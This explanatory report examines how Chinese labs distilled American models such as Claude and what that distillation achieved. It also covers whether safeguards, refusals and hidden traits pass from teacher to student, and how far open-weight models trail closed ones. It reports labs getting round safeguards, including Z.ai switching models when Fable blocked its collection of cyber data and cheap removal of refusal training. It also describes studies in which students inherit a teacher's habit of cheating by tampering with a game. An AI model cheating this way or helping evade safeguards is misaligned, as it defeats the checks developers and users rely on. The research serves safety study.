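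Many of these exchanges probably never became training examples. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off Claude's replies as their own models' work. Anthropic found that Moonshot saved at least some of these replies for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help build its training software, which is ordinary use of a coding assistant and not distillation, although Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. But counting requests from suspicious accounts misses some material, such as the transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude that SenseTime bought from data vendors.

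Outsiders can't check the attributions, because Anthropic holds the records. It also competes with the accused labs and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China, so it has reasons to want the accusations believed. But the accusations are specific enough for the companies to dispute, and the companies have said little. The three labs accused in February had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba did not immediately answer a request for comment in September, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee eleven days before Anthropic's first disclosure.

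### The American agencies and the Chinese documents

The White House made the same accusation in April 2026, in a memo to federal agencies from Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, another Chinese developer. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (xAI's model) since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness.

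The advisory lists which models each company distilled and for what purpose. MiniMax used Claude and Gemini models to improve the reasoning and programming of its M2 model, and StepFun used Claude and GPT models to improve Step 4's coding. By mid-2026, Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, as Stan (2026) also reports in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

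Some of these lists don't fit the claims around them. The agencies name twelve models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period ended and long after R1's release in January. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, which may account for part of the list. Moonshot's list includes OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, so it mixes models that Moonshot was allowed to distill with ones it wasn't. The general finding that the companies collected American models' outputs still holds, but these problems are a reason not to rely on the advisory for which models were used to train which.

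The agencies go further and call distillation the "core" of the companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is good evidence of how badly a lab wanted the data, but a lab can collect a lot of text and still get most of its model's ability from other sources.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for evidence of distillation, and AsiaOne published the findings in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A November 2024 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University describes selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini, and training an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4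 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined and scored before training smaller Qwen models. A February 2026 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan describes using GPT-4o's plans to train a smaller model to coordinate agents.

These papers are better evidence that Chinese teams train on the outputs of American models than a rival's accusation, because the developers wrote them. But they describe openly published projects, some of them academic, and most of the projects are far smaller than the campaigns Anthropic reports. OpenAI's terms allow some exceptions, so not all of the papers show a breach. Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general, to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but do not tell companies to distil American models.

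Together, the records and papers leave little doubt that several Chinese labs distilled American models, and in the cases Anthropic describes they did so without permission.

### How large a share of the training text

As a rough estimate, if each of the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure contained 2,000 tokens, and all of them went into training a single model, the text from Claude would total 32 billion tokens. That would equal about 0.2% of a pre-training corpus of 15 trillion tokens, which is about the size of the one DeepSeek used for V3.

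The number of tokens per exchange is the weakest assumption. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000, because an agent's work on a programming task can fill many pages. His total for Moonshot and MiniMax is 150 to 400 billion tokens, or 1% to 2.7% of the same corpus. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 300 billion tokens at 2,000 each, but 1.5 to 3.8 trillion at Lambert's lengths. The larger total is so far above any published fine-tuning set that Alibaba's exchanges must have been shorter or it must have discarded most of them.

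These percentages may understate the contribution, because a lab uses Claude's answers near the end of training, where each token has much more influence on how the model behaves. The 4.3 billion tokens that taught DeepSeek's six distilled models to reason would be only 0.03% of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens of web pages.

Post-training sets are therefore a more useful comparison. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* describes public sets including Tülu 3, from 2024, with about 500 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, with about 10 billion. Lambert puts Olmo 3's equivalent set at 20 billion and considers ten times that quite reasonable. Even the low estimate of 32 billion tokens would exceed all three. Lambert concludes that Moonshot and MiniMax collected enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully.

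Lambert calls the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. They would have helped a small model with no reasoning ability, but DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model that could write its own training data. But he wrote this in February, and by September Anthropic was reporting 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks. His judgement about the amount no longer holds for DeepSeek, though his doubts about what a lab can do with such data still apply.

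Token counts also don't measure the effect of a teacher model's grades and practice tasks, which add little of its text to the training set. Z.ai had Claude judge outputs, filter data and write tasks with tests and solutions.

### Evidence that the answers helped

Anthropic reports from its own experiments that distillation can bring large gains in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the labs collected. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) says that a student model trained on the full reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, while one trained on summaries of those traces scored 71.8%. This difference of 8.6 percentage points measures only what the full traces added over the summaries, so the total gain from learning from Claude could be larger. How much of that gain a Chinese lab would get depends on how good its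 model already was.

The labs' behaviour also suggests that distillation helps their models. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and a company probably wouldn't keep that up if the data didn't improve its models. Anthropic says Alibaba used the data to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

Lambert accepts that distillation helps, but he thinks most of the benefit comes early in post-training, when a lab fine-tunes its model on worked examples. Distillation is especially useful to a lab entering a field where it has little data. His example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American models are far ahead. A lab could collect a frontier model's answers to similar problems and start training its own model on them. It would then still have to generate and filter more data and train the model with long reinforcement learning.

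Reinforcement learning limits what a teacher can supply, because the student has to produce the attempts itself. Lambert notes that generating these attempts takes most of the compute in this stage. As labs have spent more on reinforcement learning, the share of a model's final ability that comes from the initial examples has shrunk. Developers also can't just train on the best available answers. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly make a student worse, and in open projects the most useful teacher has sometimes been a smaller model that nobody expected to do well.

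There is good evidence that distillation improves models, particularly in agentic coding, which most of the campaigns targeted. How much it has improved any released Chinese model is unknown. Lambert explains why the benefit should decline as a share of the total, but he offers no measurements from inside these labs, and Anthropic's test did not use any of the labs' training processes.

### Whether the labs could have managed without it

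An American official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously and none gave figures. Anthropic is slightly more cautious than the official, saying the labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

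Lambert argues that if training on a strong model's outputs were enough, other developers could easily have caught up with Z.ai's GLM or Kimi K3 by training on those models' outputs, and they have not. This is a good argument that a lab needs much more than a teacher model, but a lab might still need Claude's answers as well as good engineering.

DeepSeek's R1 paper contains more direct evidence. Before making R1, DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to the pre-trained version of V3, without first showing it examples of reasoning. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, close to R1's 79.8%. So DeepSeek could produce a model that reasoned well in mathematics without training it on a teacher model's reasoning traces. American models may still have contributed indirectly, because V3 learned from web pages, and by 2024 the web contained plenty of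 text written by ChatGPT. The result is also weak evidence about the long agentic tasks for which the labs turned to Claude in 2026, where the answer is often harder for a program to check.

The argument that rival labs depend on distillation is stronger when it is about time and money. Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power. A lab that can't buy enough advanced chips to generate its own training data can pay for answers generated on someone else's chips, without investing in a large cluster. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. The agencies object that DeepSeek's much-quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

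*Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from the investor Kevin Xu's newsletter Interconnected, predicts that an end to distillation would temporarily set back the labs that rely on it, with independent labs suffering most. Large technology companies have their own sources of data, such as Xiaomi's records of device use and the videos held by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Having such data evidently doesn't stop a lab from wanting Claude's as well, since Anthropic attributes the biggest distillation campaign to Alibaba, another large technology company.

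Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence of a 90% to 99% reduction in the data distillers obtain. This may already be providing a partial test of whether Chinese labs depend on Claude. If they do, their next models should fall behind in agentic coding, and if those models keep pace, the claim of dependence will be hard to defend. The test is only partial because a lab can switch to distilling a different model. When Z.ai found that the safeguards on Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, were spoiling its attempts to collect cybersecurity data, it turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model.

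### The dispute over Kimi K3

Anthropic made Fable 5 public on 1 July 2026. On 16 July Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which matched leading closed models on some tests. On 22 July Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable in developing K3, using an internal platform built for distilling American models on a large scale. American officials also raised the possibility of sanctions.

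Moonshot had not commented by the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). The company's closest thing to a denial was a joke by team member Randy Xia that researching, distilling, training and releasing a new frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record, which the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation "entirely unfounded". China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected it and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's summary in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

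Several Western researchers also doubted the timing. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, said nobody could distil that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks. Lambert thought Fable probably had no impact on K3, although it could help later models. Others pointed to the lack of published evidence and to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

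Fable was released too late to be the source of most of K3's ability, unless Moonshot had access to it before its public release, but a small contribution is just possible. Anthropic's September figure for Moonshot works out at roughly 250,000 exchanges a day. At that rate Moonshot could have collected 3.7 million in 15 days, more than four times the number of samples DeepSeek used for its distilled models, and a short extra round of fine-tuning takes only days. Moonshot would still have had to filter the data, fit it into a nearly finished model and check that it hadn't made anything worse, and few developers would take that risk just before a launch.

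In their September advisory, the agencies repeated the charge more firmly, writing that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, but they gave no amount or date. Two days later, Anthropic said Moonshot's campaign had mainly targeted Opus, an older and less powerful line of Claude models. Over ten days, Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests on to Claude, and the great majority went to Opus. Anthropic also reported that Moonshot had extracted Claude's reasoning traces for training. Opus is therefore a much more plausible teacher for K3 than Fable, a possibility missing from much of the argument about the 15 days.

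Anthropic could help settle how much Fable contributed to K3 by publishing the number, dates and topics of the Fable requests it traced to Moonshot between 1 and 16 July. Moonshot could let outside testers examine a copy of K3 saved in June. If that copy did about as well as the released model, Fable contributed almost nothing. Neither step would show how much K3 gained from Claude as a whole. To measure that, Moonshot would have to repeat K3's post-training without any text from Claude, perhaps on a smaller model to save money, and compare the results.

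Lambert attributes Chinese models' habit of calling themselves Claude to fine-tuning on Claude's text. Catching K3 doing this would not show that its lab had queried Fable, because text from Opus would have the same effect and the lab could have bought the transcripts from a reseller.

### Distillation among American labs, and from Chinese ones

American companies also distil one another's models. Elon Musk said in court that AI companies generally distil other AI companies, then answered "Partly" when asked whether xAI had done so with OpenAI's models. Lambert writes in Interconnects that xAI is probably the largest company willing to distil a competitor's models. Musk's answer shows that xAI distilled OpenAI's models, but not how much its Grok models gained.

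The evidence is better for developers who publish their training data. Anyone can look through Nemotron's post-training datasets for the text that Nvidia took from Chinese open-weight models. Ai2 used both open and closed models as teachers for Olmo. It generated part of Olmo 3's synthetic data with millions of processor hours on a government supercomputer and with donated cloud credits, because it had far less computing power of its own. Lambert thinks Chinese labs that buy answers through an API are also making up for a lack of computing power.

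According to the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the American start-up Thinking Machines pre-trained its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning it with text generated by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Thinking Machines could do this lawfully because Kimi's weights are open. If Kimi K2.5 had learned from Claude, some of Claude's influence will have reached Inkling through Kimi.

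Kimi's text gave Thinking Machines a quicker start, but the company might still have built Inkling without it. It had done its own pre-training and could have used another teacher model or paid people to write the first examples, though that would have taken more time or money. A Chinese lab that starts its fine-tuning with Claude's answers has similar alternatives, although a shortage of chips makes some of them more expensive.

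## Which safeguards and habits pass from teacher to student

Anthropic's claim that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep their teachers' safeguards holds better for some safeguards than for others. System-level safeguards never transfer, because they are not part of the text a student learns from. Refusal training affects that text only when the teacher declines a request, and a student can copy refusals only if the distiller's data contain them. The teacher may also have dispositions, such as a tendency to cheat at tasks, that affect its writing too subtly for a reader to notice. A student can sometimes pick these up without anyone intending it.

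### Copying refusals

A lab that wants to copy a teacher's reasoning or coding skills has little reason to ask it about nerve agents, and would probably discard any refusals as failed answers. In *DART* (2026), a student learned a stronger model's reasoning about when to treat groups of people differently, but not the restraint that kept the teacher's answers safe.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested whether students inherit a refusal that nothing in their training data triggers. They trained teachers to refuse whenever certain common words appeared together in a prompt, and the teachers did so at least 99% of the time. Students that learned from the teachers' text, either number sequences or answers to ordinary instructions, refused at most 3% of prompts containing those words. Students that learned from the teachers'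 probabilities on ordinary instructions refused 19% to 85.5% of them. Real safety refusals also depend on a particular kind of prompt, so a distiller who gets only text from a closed model shouldn't expect its refusals to transfer with its coding skills.

Training a student on deliberately collected refusals doesn't guarantee that it becomes safer either. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and fine-tuned three open-weight models on its answers. They then tested the models on 3,150 other harmful prompts. After fine-tuning, the share of prompts that produced unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Google's Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. It also rose from 12.5% to 13.9% for Meta's Llama-3-8B,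 but that change could be due to chance. The teacher's rate was 3.1%.

About a third of o1-mini's answers discussed sensitive subjects carefully instead of plainly refusing, and a small student may learn from them that such subjects are acceptable without learning where o1-mini stopped. Removing these answers reduced the damage and in some cases reversed it. The students also lost five to eight percentage points on a test of school mathematics, which suggests that fine-tuning overwrote some of their earlier training, perhaps including their training to refuse.

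Other methods work better. *SafeSteer* (2026) used on-policy distillation with a teacher that refused nearly all requests, including harmless ones, and reports that its students learned the safe behaviour without refusing harmless requests. The method also affects protections a student already has. According to *aiXamine* (2026), distilling DeepSeek-R1 into Qwen2.5-14B sharply reduced the model's resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, while another company's distillation method increased it.

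A developer can also add refusal training after distillation, though this may make the model refuse harmless requests too. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), two safety-trained versions of DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight distilled Qwen model refused more harmful requests than the original, but they also refused 36.4% and 41.2% of harmless prompts, up from 1.6%. A distilled model can therefore have safeguards. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, for example, refuses most openly malicious hacking requests, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Once a model's weights are public, however, anyone can remove its refusal training for a few hundred dollars, as Toh and Jain note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

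### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student could acquire a teacher's preference from data unrelated to that preference. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters instruct a teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, and fine-tune a student on the rest without showing it the instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before the fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues also passed on broadly harmful behaviour through numbers, code and reasoning traces.

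The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues explained this with a mathematical argument about models that start from the same weights, which is easiest to see in a simplified case. Suppose that learning to love cats changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how small changes to the shared starting weights alter the outputs on the number prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

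$$\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

The product is positive whenever the teacher's change has any effect on the numbers. Imitating the numbers therefore moves the student's weights partly in the direction that gave the teacher its preference for cats, even though the numbers are unrelated to cats. The argument doesn't apply to a student with different starting weights, because it has a different $J$ and the same change to its weights would have a different effect.

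*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises two findings from later experiments that traced the signal more precisely. Most of the transfer comes from a few positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens. An instruction such as "love cats" has much the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activations, and the student learns a similar vector.

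### Transfer between different models

Several groups have since looked for subliminal learning between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals and found that none passed between Ai2's OLMo and Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen students of a cat-loving OLMo teacher named cats 1.2% of the time, down from 2.0% before training. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. A Qwen student trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters, but a student based on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%, about the same as without the teacher. Training Nemotron directly on letter counting brought its score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

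Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between different models, but it was much weaker than between models with a shared base. They trained thousands of small students on number sequences and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any untreated student had. With a shared base model from the Pythia family, 97% did, and their probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When teacher and student had different starting weights and saw their pre-training data in a different order, 19% did, with a typical rise of 0.8 percentage points.

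On-policy distillation was less restrictive, and a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of this transfer came from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names, which a person checking the text would not see. When Tang and colleagues removed those names from the calculation, the effect dropped sharply, and it almost disappeared between two Pythia models of different sizes.

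Preference data, in which each example marks one of two answers as better, are another exception. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that when a biased model selects the existing examples that best fit its bias, training on them passes the bias to students from other model families. As a defence, the paper offers a method that recovers a written description of the hidden trait from the data.

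Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is even with a shared base. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. They found no transfer when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the wording around the question. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it was given the same opening instruction as in training, but in only 12.9% without it. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, in a much smaller model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. But because a trait can fade when the opening instruction changes, this kind of transfer is a less reliable route for misbehaviour than the early results suggested.

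Students can pick up more serious traits than a fondness for animals. Dubiński and colleagues steered a Qwen teacher to cheat in a chess environment where a model could win only by tampering with the game, then had it produce 100,000 number sequences. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for these sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that had not been steered to cheat. Training on text alone can also pass on a trait, but it needs far more data. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its probabilities for 90,000 number sequences showed the habit 23.5% of the time, while a student trained only on the numbers needed 4.5 million sequences and peaked at 17%.

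Hidden traits pass least easily when the student is trained only on the teacher's text and the two have unrelated base models, as when a lab distils Claude into its own model. They pass more easily between open-weight models, because so many developers start from the same Qwen weights and can read the output probabilities of one another's models. Habits that show in the text, such as a model calling itself Claude, can pass without shared weights or access to probabilities.

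### How much lost safety passes through harmless answers

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a student's safety falls when its teacher's safety has been weakened, in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They located the direction in a model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and subtracted varying amounts of it to suppress the teacher's refusals. At each strength, the teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on those answers. A control student learned from the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts.

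The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer, as judged by GPT-4.1. A more negative number means stronger suppression of refusals.

| Steering strength | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| −0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| −0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| −0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| −0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

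König and colleagues calculate a transfer ratio by dividing the increase in the student's rate of unsafe answers by the increase in the teacher's. At the strongest setting, the rate rose by 54 percentage points for the Qwen student and 88 for its teacher, a ratio of 0.61. The Llama student had a ratio of 0.32 and was almost unaffected until its teacher was answering nearly every harmful request. The Llama ratio is less certain because 19% of that teacher's outputs had become incoherent.

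The teacher and student in each pair were the same seven-billion-weight model, so these ratios are weak evidence about a Chinese model trained on Claude's answers. They apply more directly when someone fine-tunes an open-weight model on harmless-looking answers from an "uncensored" version of it. König and colleagues also did not test steering in random directions, which would have shown how much of the damage came simply from disturbing the teacher.

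Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found a similar effect in teachers that they had fine-tuned to give harmful responses in subjects such as medicine and finance. Students from the same base picked up the misbehaviour from harmless prompts, and on-policy distillation passed on more of it than training on the teacher's text. Distilling from a well-behaved teacher also restored a misaligned model's alignment. But good and bad habits may not pass equally well. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that distillation passed on teachers' mistakes disproportionately, and more so as training relied more on the teacher.

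### Whether refusals keep dangerous skills from the student

A teacher's refusals might also make its students less dangerous, because a teacher that won't write attack code gives them none to learn from. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says this might explain why Moonshot's model did well on general tests but scored less than half as high as leading American models at turning software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking, so text collected from Claude would contain few examples of it.

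*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) shows that this can happen. Researchers trained teacher models to suppress their knowledge of Korean or of some kinds of arithmetic, then distilled them into students with random starting weights. The students were harder to retrain in the missing skill than the teachers. But those students had no other source of knowledge, whereas Kimi K3 had its own pre-training, in which it could have read about software flaws. Ordinary programming skill is also useful for attacks.

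The cyber results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' full ability. This shows only that the American models had abilities their filters could block, though The Decoder takes it as support for its explanation. Refusals don't explain K3's low scores, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

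If the explanation is right, distilled models should trail further in hacking than in equally difficult harmless work. GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this prediction well. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released only four months before it. GLM-5.2 also scored only 41.7% on PortBench, a private test of translating code between programming languages, while three leading American models scored between 60.7% and 80.1%. No safety filter would block this kind of work. The gap was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, which is public. Perhaps Chinese labs tune their models to familiar tests, or their models struggle with long tasks of any kind.

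Results from earlier models support the same conclusion. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking improved only modestly on DeepSeek V3.1 in both hacking and mathematics, even though nobody filters mathematics. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier overall, but UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found it only five months behind on short hacking tasks. CAISI and UK AISI used different tests, so the comparison is rough. UK AISI adds that when a model stalls partway through a simulated attack, the reason may be that it lacks hacking skill or that it can't sustain a long plan.

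None of this rules out a smaller effect, though a lab can get around one teacher's safeguards by using another model, as Z.ai did with Fable's safeguards. The missing examples may have contributed in K3's case, but a general weakness on long, unfamiliar tasks fits the wider evidence better.

An American lab could test the idea by training two copies of one base model on the same number of its own model's answers, one set collected with the cyber filters on and the other with them off. If the idea is right, the copy trained on filtered answers should do worse at building attacks but equally well at harmless programming of similar length. A cheaper test is to fine-tune K3, whose weights are public, on a small number of attack examples. If its scores rose sharply, K3 probably already had the underlying skill and lacked only the examples.

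### What a developer can infer from the teacher's record

A closed model's safety record usually reflects both its filters and its refusal training. A student doesn't inherit the filters and may learn few of the refusals, so a teacher's low rate of harmful answers is poor evidence that its student will rarely give them. Even if the teacher refuses strictly, the student can acquire dangerous skills in pre-training or from another teacher.

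A teacher's bad behavior is stronger evidence about how the student will behave when both models share a base. If such a teacher cheats or readily answers harmful requests, the developer should expect some of the same behavior in the student, even after removing every suspicious example from the training data. The risk is smaller when the teacher is unrelated and the developer has access only to its text, though preference data can still pass on a bias.

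In either case the developer has to test the student itself, before and after distillation. Testing only in English would miss some of the damage. Zhang and colleagues' Gemma student gave unsafe answers to 24.2% of harmful prompts in Arabic, Korean and Thai, up from 5.6%. The tests should also include harmless requests, to catch excessive refusals, and tasks the student could complete by cheating.

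## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

People measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in two ways. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. The score gap is the difference in scores between the best closed and best open-weight models on the same test on the same day. Most estimates of the lag in 2026 fall between three and seven months. The score gap varies much more from test to test, and it can grow while the lag stays the same.

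### Time behind and points behind

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines an open-weight model's lag as the time between the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high and the open-weight model's release. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and lagged 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, the first closed model to reach that level. Claude Fable 5 scored 60, nine points higher than GLM-5.2.

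Suppose that the longest task closed models can complete doubles every four months, and that open-weight models follow exactly four months behind.

| Month | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 4 | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 8 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 12 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |

The lag stays at four months, and the closed model can always do tasks twice as long, but the difference in task length grows from 30 minutes to four hours within a year.

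A test can hide the gap between two models when both score near its maximum. On 30 school competition problems, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 98.6% and GPT-5.5 at 100%, so the test couldn't show how much better GPT-5.5 might be at harder mathematics.

### The lag in general ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. By this measure, open-weight models lagged by an average of four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The gap in index scores averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

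Epoch's rule favors open-weight models. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the average lag rises to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it was released in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so on scores alone K2.6 was at least five months behind. But K2.6's uncertainty range ran from 148 to 159, so under Epoch's rule it could count as level with models released after Gemini 3 Pro.

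Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead uses data from the evaluation group METR, which estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6 this was about 12 hours. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's figures and found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about 4.4 months, and that the task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months. Together, these imply that the leading closed model can handle tasks about $2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$ times as long as the leading open-weight model can.

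In the same fit, open-weight models doubled their task length every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months, but such forecasts have a poor record. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extrapolated the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not take this date very seriously, because the average lag over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months.

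Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured a lag of 93 days on 3 December, using a related index designed for comparing models over time. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December. Raschka's release-day figures measure open-weight models when they are closest to the frontier, while Epoch's average includes the waits between releases, so one would expect Epoch's figure to be somewhat higher.

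CAISI's estimates of the overall lag are longer than Epoch's, at six months for GLM-5.2 and eight for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of successes and failures. On its scale, a model 400 points ahead has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the weaker model solves half the tasks at some difficulty, the stronger one solves about 91%. Some of CAISI's tests are private, which may be why its estimates are longer.

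### The lag in hacking

In July 2026, UK AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking weak encryption. The easiest tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest suited experts with over ten years of it. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

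UK AISI also ran the models in The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours to attack from start to finish. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. UK AISI used GLM-5.2's results on both kinds of test to estimate a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It is less confident in the simulation results because it has fewer simulations than short tasks.

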